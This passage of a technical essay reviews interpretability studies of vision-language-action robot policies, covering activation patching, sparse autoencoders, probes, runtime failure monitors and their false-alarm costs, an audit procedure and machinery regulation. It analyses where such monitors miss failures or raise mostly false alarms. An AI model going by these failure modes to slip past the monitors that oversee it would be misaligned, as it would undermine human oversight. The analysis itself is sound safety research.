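Only pi-0.5's result is clear. OpenVLA-OFT's rate rises to 96.4 per cent when ties are excluded, and X-VLA's falls to 39.5 per cent when the comparison uses action vectors. GR00T's main figure is 57.0 per cent, but the table, which covers only rollouts with saved trajectories, gives 6.7 per cent. Ties are too rare to explain that gap, so it must come from the metric or the choice of rollouts.

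A rate near 50 per cent is also hard to interpret. As a control, Grant and colleagues overwrote pi-0.5's activations with random vectors of the same length. The robot then did neither task properly, and its movements were closer to task A in about half of the rollouts, as expected by chance. SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent could therefore mean that the recording determined the robot's behaviour in half of the rollouts, or that the edit mostly disrupted its movements.

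The test on ACT could have shown whether the effect requires a language model. But copying activations between ACT's two tasks left every movement bit-for-bit identical, so the edit probably did not reach the part of the network that computes movements.

### Stored coordinates or a recording?

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a pi-0.5 model fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. Injecting activations from one task into another redirected the arm in all 26 rollouts. Injecting in the opposite direction redirected it in 18 of 26, and in the other eight the arm first reached for the injected task's target, a soft toy, but failed to grasp it. Random vectors only made the arm move incoherently.

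The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recorded task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the original position. It closed its gripper on empty air or, when two blocks had been swapped, stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert holds a motor program tied to positions in the workspace. If the activations represented "the red block" instead, one might expect the arm to find the block in its new place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the positions might be relative to the rest of the scene, which they could have tested by shifting the whole simulated world.

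There is a simpler explanation. The edit overwrites the expert's last layer, and after that layer only a final readout remains. Whatever the expert had computed from the current camera images is gone. The movement then depends on the recording and on one other thing, the random noise from which the expert starts:

final movement = recorded movement + (new noise − recorded noise)

When the researchers also reused the recorded noise, as they did on the UR10e, the simulated policy reproduced the recorded movement exactly. Replaying a recording of the motor commands would also send the arm to the old position 50 times out of 50, so this result alone doesn't show that the policy has a concept of coordinates.

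This also makes the 99.6 per cent in simulation less surprising. Those runs used fresh noise, which in two checks shifted a single movement by two to nearly four times its size. The noise hardly affected the override rate because the rate compares directions over a whole rollout. The rate is also fairly insensitive to the order of steps, since playing the recorded steps in shuffled order still gave 87 per cent in one test.

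A further experiment mixed the recording with the live activations at both layers in turn. With an even mix at each layer, 34 of 35 rollouts counted as task A. If the last layer mostly passes its input through, the final vector was about three quarters recording, so the result may not show that the policy follows the recording even when it can still respond to the scene.

On the UR10e, the same policy reached the displaced object when it was given the ordinary instruction without any injection. So the policy can use the camera to correct its reach, and the injected activations cause it to keep reaching for old positions.

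Separate evidence suggests that pi-0.5 depends too much on familiar positions. On LIBERO-PRO, a test that moves the objects in LIBERO's scenes, its success rate fell from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. On one long task, it failed on all 25 random starting layouts in one block but succeeded on most of the neighbouring ones. These failures are consistent with a policy that has partly memorised trajectories, but also with one that detects the new position and aims badly.

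One could separate the explanations by injecting activations into an early layer and then moving the object. The later layers would still receive the current image, so if the arm went to the old position anyway, that would be much better evidence of stored coordinates.

### What averaging removes

An experiment by Jin and colleagues with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gives more evidence about what the action expert needs. In pi-0.5, the expert processes 50 action tokens at a time, one for each of the next 50 movements. Their SAEs use the same alignment, pairing token j with the moment j steps ahead.

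Grant and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on single tokens and another on the average of all the action tokens. They then ran the policies with the SAEs' reconstructions in place of the real activations. For the SAEs trained on averages, every token received the same reconstructed vector. The table shows average success.

| Policy | No SAE | SAE on single tokens | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
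| Pi-0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The averaged SAEs for pi-0.5 explained over 95 per cent of the variance, yet the policy almost always failed with them. These SAEs learned to reconstruct the average accurately, but averaging can remove information the policy needs. For example, a plan to move 3 cm forward, pause and move 3 cm back averages to no movement.

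Averaging did little harm in SmolVLA and GR00T, so their action tokens must either differ less from one another or differ in ways the later layers don't need. X-VLA even did better with averages than with single tokens. Grant and colleagues suggest that its tokens are more uniform and that averaging filters out noise.

Much of the damage also depends on how the reconstruction goes back into the network. Instead of replacing each token's vector, one can add only the change that the SAE makes to the average:

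replacement: h_i′ = SAE(average)

addition: h_i′ = h_i + SAE(average) − average

Addition preserves the differences between tokens. In single test settings, switching from replacement to addition raised success from 0 to 73.3 per cent in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82 per cent in GR00T and from 3.3 to 100 per cent in X-VLA. Nobody has reported the same comparison for pi-0.5. Swann and colleagues also averaged tokens to find their features, but they steered by adding a direction.

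A policy may use the information in some of its parts but not in others. Averaging activations across tokens preserves X-VLA's movements but not its instruction. When the researchers edited activations to supply a missing instruction, the edit worked in 54 of 90 rollouts through an SAE on single tokens and in 2 of 90 through an SAE on the average.

A policy's success under averaging can also be misleading. With averaged SAEs in pi-0.5's PaliGemma, the success rate was zero for layers 0 to 12 but 60 to 85 per cent for layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that PaliGemma's late vectors vary little with position. But an edit to a late PaliGemma layer has fewer paths to the action expert, so it may do less damage whatever the vectors contain.

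### Instructions that a probe can read and the robot doesn't follow

A linear probe identified the type of instruction from pi-0.5's activations with 99.3 per cent accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues instructed pi-0.5 not to do a task, it did it in 29 of 30 trials.

The probe result is less impressive than it seems, because the instruction is part of the input. The behavioural test also has a weakness, since a policy trained only on instructions to do things has had no reason to learn "not", and the negated instruction still names the usual objects and actions.

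Tests with other instructions show that pi-0.5 depends on language to some extent. With no instruction, its success rate fell from 92.8 to 55.0 per cent on the LIBERO tasks about spatial relations, from 87.6 to 31.6 on those about objects, and from 93.2 to 5.8 on those about goals. But changing the object's name in the instruction without changing the scene did not significantly change where the gripper ended up. Grant and colleagues conclude that pi-0.5 needs an object's name to start moving but doesn't use it to decide where to go.

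The layout of the tasks explains much of the pattern. All ten goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction. In the object tasks, each scene has its own usual target. When the instruction was missing or wrong, GR00T's success fell from 97 per cent to zero on the goal tasks but stayed between 50 and 77 per cent on the object tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA showed a similar contrast.

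Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object that was also visible and within reach, so the robot could carry out the new instruction. They tested pi-0.5, GR00T N1.7 (a later version of GR00T) and two world-action models, which predict images as well as actions.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the object now requested | Went for the scene's usual object |
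|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Pi-0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes could still identify the newly requested object with high accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the new instruction had any effect on the movements as the policy computed them. They applied the policy's final action readout to earlier layers, as the logit lens does with an output head. The result is a predicted movement, so nobody can read it as a word, but two predictions can be compared:

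D = ‖prediction with the new instruction − prediction with the original one‖² / (number of values)

The predictions changed most when the instruction was a random sentence, less when it named a different visible object, and least when it named an object that wasn't in the scene. The instruction therefore reaches the part of the network that generates movements but rarely changes the target. Early layers may not use the same coordinates as the readout, so the order of these differences matters more than their sizes. The order was the same in all four models.

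The reason the target stays the same is less certain. Instruction tokens contributed little to the attention used to generate the movements, and the token naming the new object sometimes still attended to the old one. After fine-tuning, the activations also grouped more by scene and less by object. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the training data, in which a scene usually came with the same target. A policy can do well on such data without learning to choose a target from the instruction. Not every VLA behaves this way, since noun edits did redirect MolmoAct2.

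### Choosing the goal and generating the movement

Grant and colleagues showed directly that policies use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't determine the goal. They replaced the instruction with a filler string of function words of the same length, and most policies could no longer identify the task. They then edited the activations at the positions of those words by adding the average difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler. They edited more tokens in X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, where the instruction mixes more freely with the image.

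| Policy | Real instruction | Filler words | Filler words plus edit | Filler words plus random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0.5 | 93% | 8% | 75% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 92% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 96% | 2% | 56% | 3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91% | 3% | 93% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 20% | 27% | 20% |

Edits computed from a different task almost never produced the chosen task. In pi-0.5, adding a single direction at every position of the instruction in layer 2 of PaliGemma was enough to produce it. In SmolVLA, one shared direction never worked, and each position needed its own vector. A goal can therefore be a single direction in one policy and a pattern spread over several tokens in another. Edits at layers 9 and 13 of PaliGemma had failed in an earlier trial, which suggests that pi-0.5 processes the instruction in early layers.

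The result meets the grade of use, at least for four of the five policies. But the test was narrow, because the researchers computed each edit from successful runs in the same scene and no other instruction competed with the edit.

Grant and colleagues think the vision-language part of these policies selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. In pi-0.5, injecting another task's activations into the expert made the robot reach for the wrong place. Injecting them into PaliGemma, the vision-language part, made it stall until time ran out. Part of this difference comes from the method, because overwriting the end of the expert replays a complete movement, while injecting mismatched activations into PaliGemma gives the expert contradictory inputs.

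The probe results also support this split, but less clearly. The probes recovered some of the robot's physical state from the expert, with an R² of 0.45, and almost none from PaliGemma. They could identify goals from both, with accuracy peaking at 76.4 per cent in PaliGemma and 66.4 per cent in the expert. The evidence from SmolVLA is weaker. Injection through its expert produced movements like the other task's in 15.8 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent through its vision-language part.

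Removing single features gives a sense of how much readable information a policy can do without. In pi-0.5, the top SAE feature for a concept such as "open" could alone separate the long LIBERO tasks that involve opening something from those that don't. But on the object tasks, removing features chosen for their concepts left success at 93 per cent, while removing one that tracked the movements lowered it by 14 percentage points. Across the policies, removing a concept's feature had no effect on success in 28 per cent of cases in SmolVLA and 92 per cent in OpenVLA-OFT. Success may sometimes have held up because other features carry the same information.

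### Which words reach the action expert

If the instruction does influence movements, some of its words may matter more than others. To find those words, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of long LIBERO tasks, changing the instruction in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions ("right" for "left") or the names of objects not in the scene, or they removed the instruction.

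They then patched activations from the original run into the changed one, layer by layer in the action expert, and measured the change in error against the demonstrated movement. Because a full patching run for every layer is expensive, they first estimated the effects with attribution patching:

estimated effect = (original activation − changed activation) · (slope of the error at the changed activation)

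The estimate assumes the error changes linearly with the activation. Suppose an activation affects a later layer only when it is above zero, and its value is −1 with the changed instruction and 2 with the original. The slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero, even though replacing the −1 with 2 would change the error.

The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in pi-0.5. For reversed directions, the estimates for several layers of pi-0.5 were near zero or slightly positive, while actual patching gave clearly negative effects. A negative effect means that restoring the original activation reduced the error, as expected from a layer that carries the instruction. Any map of pi-0.5 that relies on these estimates is therefore doubtful, including much of this study's own map.

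Some results are better supported. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had surprisingly little effect in either model, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding. In GR00T, replacing an object's name with the name of an absent object had about as much effect as replacing it with a synonym. Reversing directions had some of the largest effects. One reason may be that a model can guess from the image which objects a task involves, but not which of two plates the instruction refers to.

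In GR00T, reversing a direction strongly affected the error but barely changed the overall arrangement of the activations. The size of a change in a representation is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the policy uses it. The effects in GR00T also varied across layers according to whether they take in information from the vision-language model.

Grant and colleagues found that pi-0.5 hardly responded to object names, while Wulff and Cangelosi found that words affect its computation. Both findings can be true because a change in a single predicted movement may be too small to alter the outcome of a rollout. Wulff and Cangelosi ran no rollouts. They also compared every movement with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly followed an instruction changed from "left" to "right" would have had a larger error. Their results show that words affect the predicted movement, but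 they don't show that the policy understands the words.

### Visible danger

The same gap could matter for safety if a policy's activations reflected a hazard but the policy carried on with its task. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) gave three VLAs (GR00T N1.7, X-VLA and VLA-JEPA) frames from about 1,500 generated household videos in which a robot causes harm, for example by starting a kitchen fire. The instruction was always "complete the household task". The paper measured how unusual each frame-to-frame change in a model's activations was compared with changes in calm parts of the videos.

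The activations changed most unusually at the moment when the harm became visible. The effect was clear in the vision and language parts and weaker in the part that generates movements. To see how the policies would act, Vo and Phung rebuilt the position of the gripper and the danger in a simulator and computed

R = (distance to the danger before − distance after) / (length of the movement)

which is 1 for a movement straight at the danger and −1 for one straight away from it. A short movement in a random direction would score above 0.5 about a quarter of the time. On one set of videos, all three models mostly scored above 0.5. On the other, two did, while X-VLA moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

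The evidence doesn't establish that the policies notice danger, or that they ignore it. Harmful events involve sudden movement, and when Vo and Phung controlled for movement and changes in appearance, the internal response shrank to about a third. Under the strictest controls, only GR00T's language part still showed a significant response after the harm appeared. There are also no calm frames to compare the robot's movements against, and a robot that reaches towards the middle of the table in every video would approach whatever goes wrong there.

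### Errors despite visible evidence

Most VLAs start from vision-language models, so some of this may be present before any robot training. *Encoded but Unused* estimates how often two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer wrongly about an object's colour, material or shape even though the right answer is readable inside them.

The probe builds on the logit lens. For each image token on the object, it checks at every layer whether, for example, "red" ranks above the other colours. A small classifier then combines the results. This test is easier than choosing a word for the patch from the whole vocabulary. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Together, the two probes found the evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

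Probes make mistakes, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise over the object, which should make the evidence harder to find, and ran the probes again:

lower bound = 1 − (errors without detected evidence) / (errors without detected evidence after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6 per cent of the errors. The reported bound, that at least 77.5 per cent of the errors contain the evidence, implies that the probes found none about 69 per cent of the time with noise. If they find none at least that often when the evidence is truly absent, then at most 0.156 / 0.69, or about 22.5 per cent, of the errors can lack it. The corresponding lower bound for Qwen is 61.0 per cent. Both bounds depend on that assumption, which could fail if a probe guesses the colour from the kind of object, since a patch recognisable as grass is probably green.

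An intervention gives some support for the diagnosis. The researchers increased the attention from the words to the object's image tokens at every layer, which corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors for which the probes had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others. Errors therefore seem easier to fix when a probe can find evidence. But about three quarters of the errors with such evidence remained even with the model's attention directed to the right place, so the model may be unable to use the evidence in the form the probe reads.

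## What can interpretability tell an auditor of a robot?

An auditor deciding whether a robot with a VLA policy may work in a kitchen needs to know how it will behave in untested situations, which is what the grade of prediction requires. Most findings about robot policies show only what a probe can decode or what changes when researchers edit the activations. How useful these findings are depends on the auditor's question.

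An auditor who finds an instruction to stop, or to leave a glass alone, in a robot's activations can't conclude that the robot will obey it. A probe could detect instructions containing "don't" in pi-0.5, but the model almost always ignored the word. It would be better evidence if swapping the activations at "don't" changed the robot's movements in a scene where it usually picks up the glass.

To judge whether the robot will fail when the scene changes, an auditor would want evidence that its movements depend on where the glass is now, not on a position stored from training. It would also help to know how far the model's activations are from those on the training data, although an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure.

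Predicting a robot's failure in time to act requires a monitor that reads the model's activations while the robot works and has a known false-alarm rate in conditions it wasn't fitted to. Researchers have made the most progress on this problem.

### A monitor built from named features

The monitor MIND, from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (November 2026), uses SAEs trained on single tokens. Its developers name the features by a fixed rule. A name such as "gripper closing next" or "bowl grasped" must be true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature is active, both in the episodes used to choose the name and in separate ones. A feature can keep the name "gripper closing next" even if it misses up to 95 per cent of the moments when the gripper is about to close.

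For each named feature, MIND records whether it is active, how much of the time it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on or off. A logistic model combines these numbers, z, into a failure score:

score = w · z + w₀

MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Because the score is a weighted sum, the developers can work out how much each concept contributed. In one simulated attempt to pick up a bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt started to go wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 per cent of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had become active.

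The table compares MIND with a similar monitor that reads the full activations without an SAE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. LingBot-VLA is another policy with an action expert.

| Policy and task | AUROC, MIND | AUROC, full activations | False alarms, MIND | False alarms, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
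| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% | 2% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 7% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 | 2% | 3% |
| Pi-0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% | 6% |
| Pi-0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13% | 13% |
| Pi-0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% | 13% |

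The two monitors detect failures about equally well, so the main benefit of the named features is that people can read them. For simulated pi-0.5, MIND caught 99 per cent of failures, compared with 95 per cent for the other monitor. MIND also raised the alarm quickly, though typically not in advance. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 steps for the other monitor.

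The near-perfect scores may also be partly due to the length of the attempts. Failed OpenVLA attempts run until time is up, which gives a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. For LingBot-VLA, the developers scored only the opening frames, where length couldn't help, and the AUROC was much lower. But many failures at lifting the pot happened after those frames, which could also explain the lower AUROC. A rule that raised an alarm only when an attempt took unusually long was much slower than MIND, firing 49 to 158 steps after the failure began.

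On the real robot, a Franka arm, the results in the table are too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The developers specified several variants in advance and also report the best one for each task, which probably overstates performance. On the stove task, the best variant caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, which is roughly when the failures began. On the cup task, the best variant caught 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts.

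MIND's explanations are less useful than its alarms. A language model turns the record of active features into a short note. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89 per cent of the language model's answers about matters such as the grasp agreed with that record. But the note gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, and a simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. The notes therefore describe the features accurately, but the features don't contain enough information to identify what went wrong.

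### Detectors that use other signals

An earlier monitor, described in *SAFE* (2025), applies a small neural network to a policy's last-layer activations. It is trained on successful and failed rollouts of some tasks, then tested on detecting failures in others. In simulation, its average AUROC on new tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, which measured distances between activations. It also did best on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks. Testing on new tasks gives better evidence of generality than testing on the training tasks, but each policy still needs its own detector.

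Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined an internal signal with a behavioural one, and neither requires examples of failure. The internal signal is the distance between the current last-layer features f and those from the training data:

distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector in training and Σ describes how the features varied, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they varied little. The behavioural signal compares successive plans. If a policy plans 50 movements and carries out 10 before planning again, the other 40 overlap with the new plan, and large disagreements between the two suggest a problem.

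Seligmann and colleagues tested both signals with pi-0.5 and X-VLA on six real-robot tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy and task. For pi-0.5, the behavioural signal identified failures more accurately than the internal signal on four tasks, about as accurately on one and less accurately on another. The internal signal tended to give earlier warnings at similar accuracy. Combining the two was the most reliable across tasks and added only 1 to 2 per cent to the computing time. They warn that the combination can miss a policy that confidently ignores an instruction, because the policy's features and plans may look normal. An auditor therefore can't rely on a failure monitor to establish whether the robot will follow instructions.

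A monitor can also work without the policy's activations. The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses camera images, processed with DINOv2, and the policy's proposed movements. It estimates whether the current scene looks like a failure and whether the proposed movements would lead to one. The main score rewards early detection and penalises false alarms, with 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that never raises an alarm.

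ReAP scored 0.65 to 0.78 in four simulated settings and beat the better of two versions of SAFE in each. On a real robot running pi-0.5, it scored higher than SAFE when the task was stacking plates (0.818 against 0.801) or picking up cubes (0.718 against 0.572), but lower when the task was folding cloth (0.603 against 0.624). A detector that used only DINOv2's average patch token scored 0.635 in a setting where SAFE scored 0.622. Much of the information SAFE gets from a policy may therefore be visible in the camera image.

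### Most alarms can be false

A monitor that detects most failures can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and would fail at 2 per cent of them. Its monitor detects 90 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of successful attempts. It would then raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
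| Successful attempts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, correspond to actual failures. A robot that stops at every alarm would stop about once in 15 attempts, and nearly three quarters of those stops would interrupt a task that was going well. It would also keep going in two attempts that fail.

Test results can hide this problem because failures are usually much more common in tests than in deployment. In *SAFE*'s real-robot experiment, half of the rollouts failed. With 500 failures and 500 successes, the monitor in the example would raise 450 real alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be real.

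Stopping the robot at every alarm is worthwhile only if detecting a failure prevents more than 49/18 (about 2.7) times the loss caused by a needless stop. That may be easy to justify for a robot carrying boiling water, but not for one sorting toy blocks.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated this for OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0.5 in simulation. They compared never intervening with stopping at each alarm, resetting the scene and trying again. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still pays is

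f* = p / (1 − p) × d × (saving per detected failure) / (cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures detected. In their model, a reset costs 1 and a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. Every failure was an attempt that ran out of time. For OpenVLA-OFT, such an attempt costs about 0.23, which is the most an alarm can save. A false alarm costs about 1.2, for the reset and the new attempt.

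With 13.7 per cent of attempts failing, the limit on false alarms would be about 3 per cent of successful attempts, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. For pi-0.5, the limit was just over 2 per cent. At the example's failure rate of 2 per cent, with the other values unchanged, it would be about 0.4 per cent, or 4 false alarms instead of 49.

None of the real monitors reduced costs compared with never stopping these two policies. One problem was that thresholds did not carry over to new rollouts. A SAFE-style monitor, set to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of successful attempts, raised them in 26.5 per cent on new data. Stopping sometimes reduced costs when the researchers weakened a policy so that it failed more often. The cost model leaves out damage and injury, so we can conclude little from it about a robot whose failures are dangerous.

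An alarm is also useless if it comes too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted the simulation from many points in each attempt and tried different responses. Of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 had any point from which continuing was likely enough to succeed. A short scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, let go if necessary and pulled back, increased the number to 34. In those 34, the last chance to succeed came at a median of step 64 out of 220, but a monitor designed to detect lack of progress raised alarms at step 133 on average.

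An auditor should therefore test a monitor together with the robot's response to its alarms. After the same alarms, the scripted recovery set the robot back much less than a reset did, but it was still not clearly better than doing nothing.

### An audit in six steps

For the kitchen robot that must leave a glass alone, earlier results suggest the following sequence:

1. Probe for the instruction at several layers, with and without the word "don't". If no probe can tell the two versions apart, the policy probably can't obey, although Othello-GPT shows that a probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. If a probe succeeds, the instruction may still have no effect, as with pi-0.5.
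2. Intervene. Copy the activations at "don't" into a run without it, with random vectors as a control. Run the full patching experiment, because the faster estimates were unreliable for pi-0.5.
3. Run full rollouts. A changed prediction may not change where the arm ends up, and an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately can still make a policy fail.
4. Move the glass and the other objects, and ask for objects the robot doesn't usually pick up in that scene. Pi-0.5 did badly on both kinds of test.
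5. Repeat the interventions on the action expert. In pi-0.5, removing a single feature did far more damage there than in PaliGemma.
6. Repeat everything on each architecture. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, pi-0.5 and SmolVLA reacted very differently to the same edits.

The sequence starts with the tests that take less effort. If an auditor has little time, the rollouts and the tests with moved objects matter most, because they show what the robot does. The first two steps are more useful for explaining a failure or deciding which scenes to try.

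### Checking the part that moves the arm

In pi-0.5, PaliGemma could correctly represent the instruction "leave the glass alone" while the action expert still generates a motion toward the glass. A check that works on PaliGemma could miss this, because the action expert has its own weights and activations.

MIND reports a check of feature names that worked in one robot model but went wrong in another. The check was to hold one feature at a high value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, which has no separate action expert, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent for 12 of 14 directions of movement. In pi-0.5's action expert, the feature tested was active when the arm was about to move in one direction, but holding it high lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. With random features held high instead, the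 share was 48 per cent.

The feature predicted the movement correctly, but strengthening it pushed the arm the other way. Probes trained with labels also pointed in the wrong direction. An engineer who tested this kind of steering on OpenVLA and then used it as a safety control for pi-0.5 could drive the arm towards something it was supposed to avoid.

The action expert is also hard to interpret because, by the time it has removed most of the noise, its input is already close to the finished movement. In the real-robot policy, 57 to 59 per cent of the variation in the expert's activations at the last step was a copy of that movement. A feature that seems to represent a decision may therefore only reflect the nearly finished movement.

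Monitoring the action expert alone isn't enough either. In simulation, MIND detected 84 per cent of pi-0.5's failures from the expert's features alone and 99 per cent when it also used PaliGemma's. On the real robot, the expert's features did worse than PaliGemma's on both tasks. Monitoring only the vision-language part could also miss information, since a linear probe could recover only 7 of 21 concepts from that part of LingBot-VLA.

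### Is it enough to test behaviour?

There is a good case for ignoring the internals, since an auditor cares about what the robot does. Rollouts alone revealed that pi-0.5 disregards "don't" and struggles when objects move. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that developers must refit internal monitors for each policy but can use external ones across policies. Without using the policy's activations, ReAP performed at least as well as SAFE in most tests. MIND's notes usually identified the wrong type of failure.

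Behavioural tests cover only the conditions someone thought to include. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result applies only to scenes like those tested, so testing a new kitchen or camera position to the same standard would take another 3,000 attempts.

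Internal evidence can help an auditor decide which of these tests to run. If patching suggests that the arm goes to stored positions, the auditor should move the objects before trying different lighting. Internal evidence may also distinguish between causes that produce the same behavior. A robot might pick up the wrong object because it ignored the instruction or because it misjudged the requested object's position, and each fault would need a different repair.

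This reply supports using interpretability to choose and explain tests, but not to replace them. There appears to be no direct comparison of testing with and without interpretability. One could give two teams the same policy and budget, let only one see the activations, and count the hazards each finds. If the team with access found more, that would justify spending part of the budget on internal evidence.

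### What standards and regulators ask for

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery. A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that require third-party assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

Whether a component belongs in this category depends on what it does and how it behaves, not on whether anyone can interpret its activations. A policy that only moves objects may fall outside the category if a separate system keeps people safe. A learned monitor that triggers a safety stop is more likely to qualify, though it is unclear whether a monitor that stops learning after installation would count as self-evolving.

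ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, describes methods for using AI within a safety function, which must work correctly to prevent harm, and for using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. For a robot, the conventional function could be a light barrier that cuts the power when someone comes too close. The barrier would work regardless of what the policy represents internally. Seligmann and colleagues likewise advise against relying on their monitor alone around people, because it offers no formal guarantee.

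ISO/IEC is preparing further guidance, the TS 22440 series, which will cover methods and architectures for both uses. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The published scope statements for TR 5469 and TS 22440 don't mention evidence about a network's internal features. For now, an auditor who asks for such evidence would have to justify the request by showing what the evidence adds to the behavioural tests.
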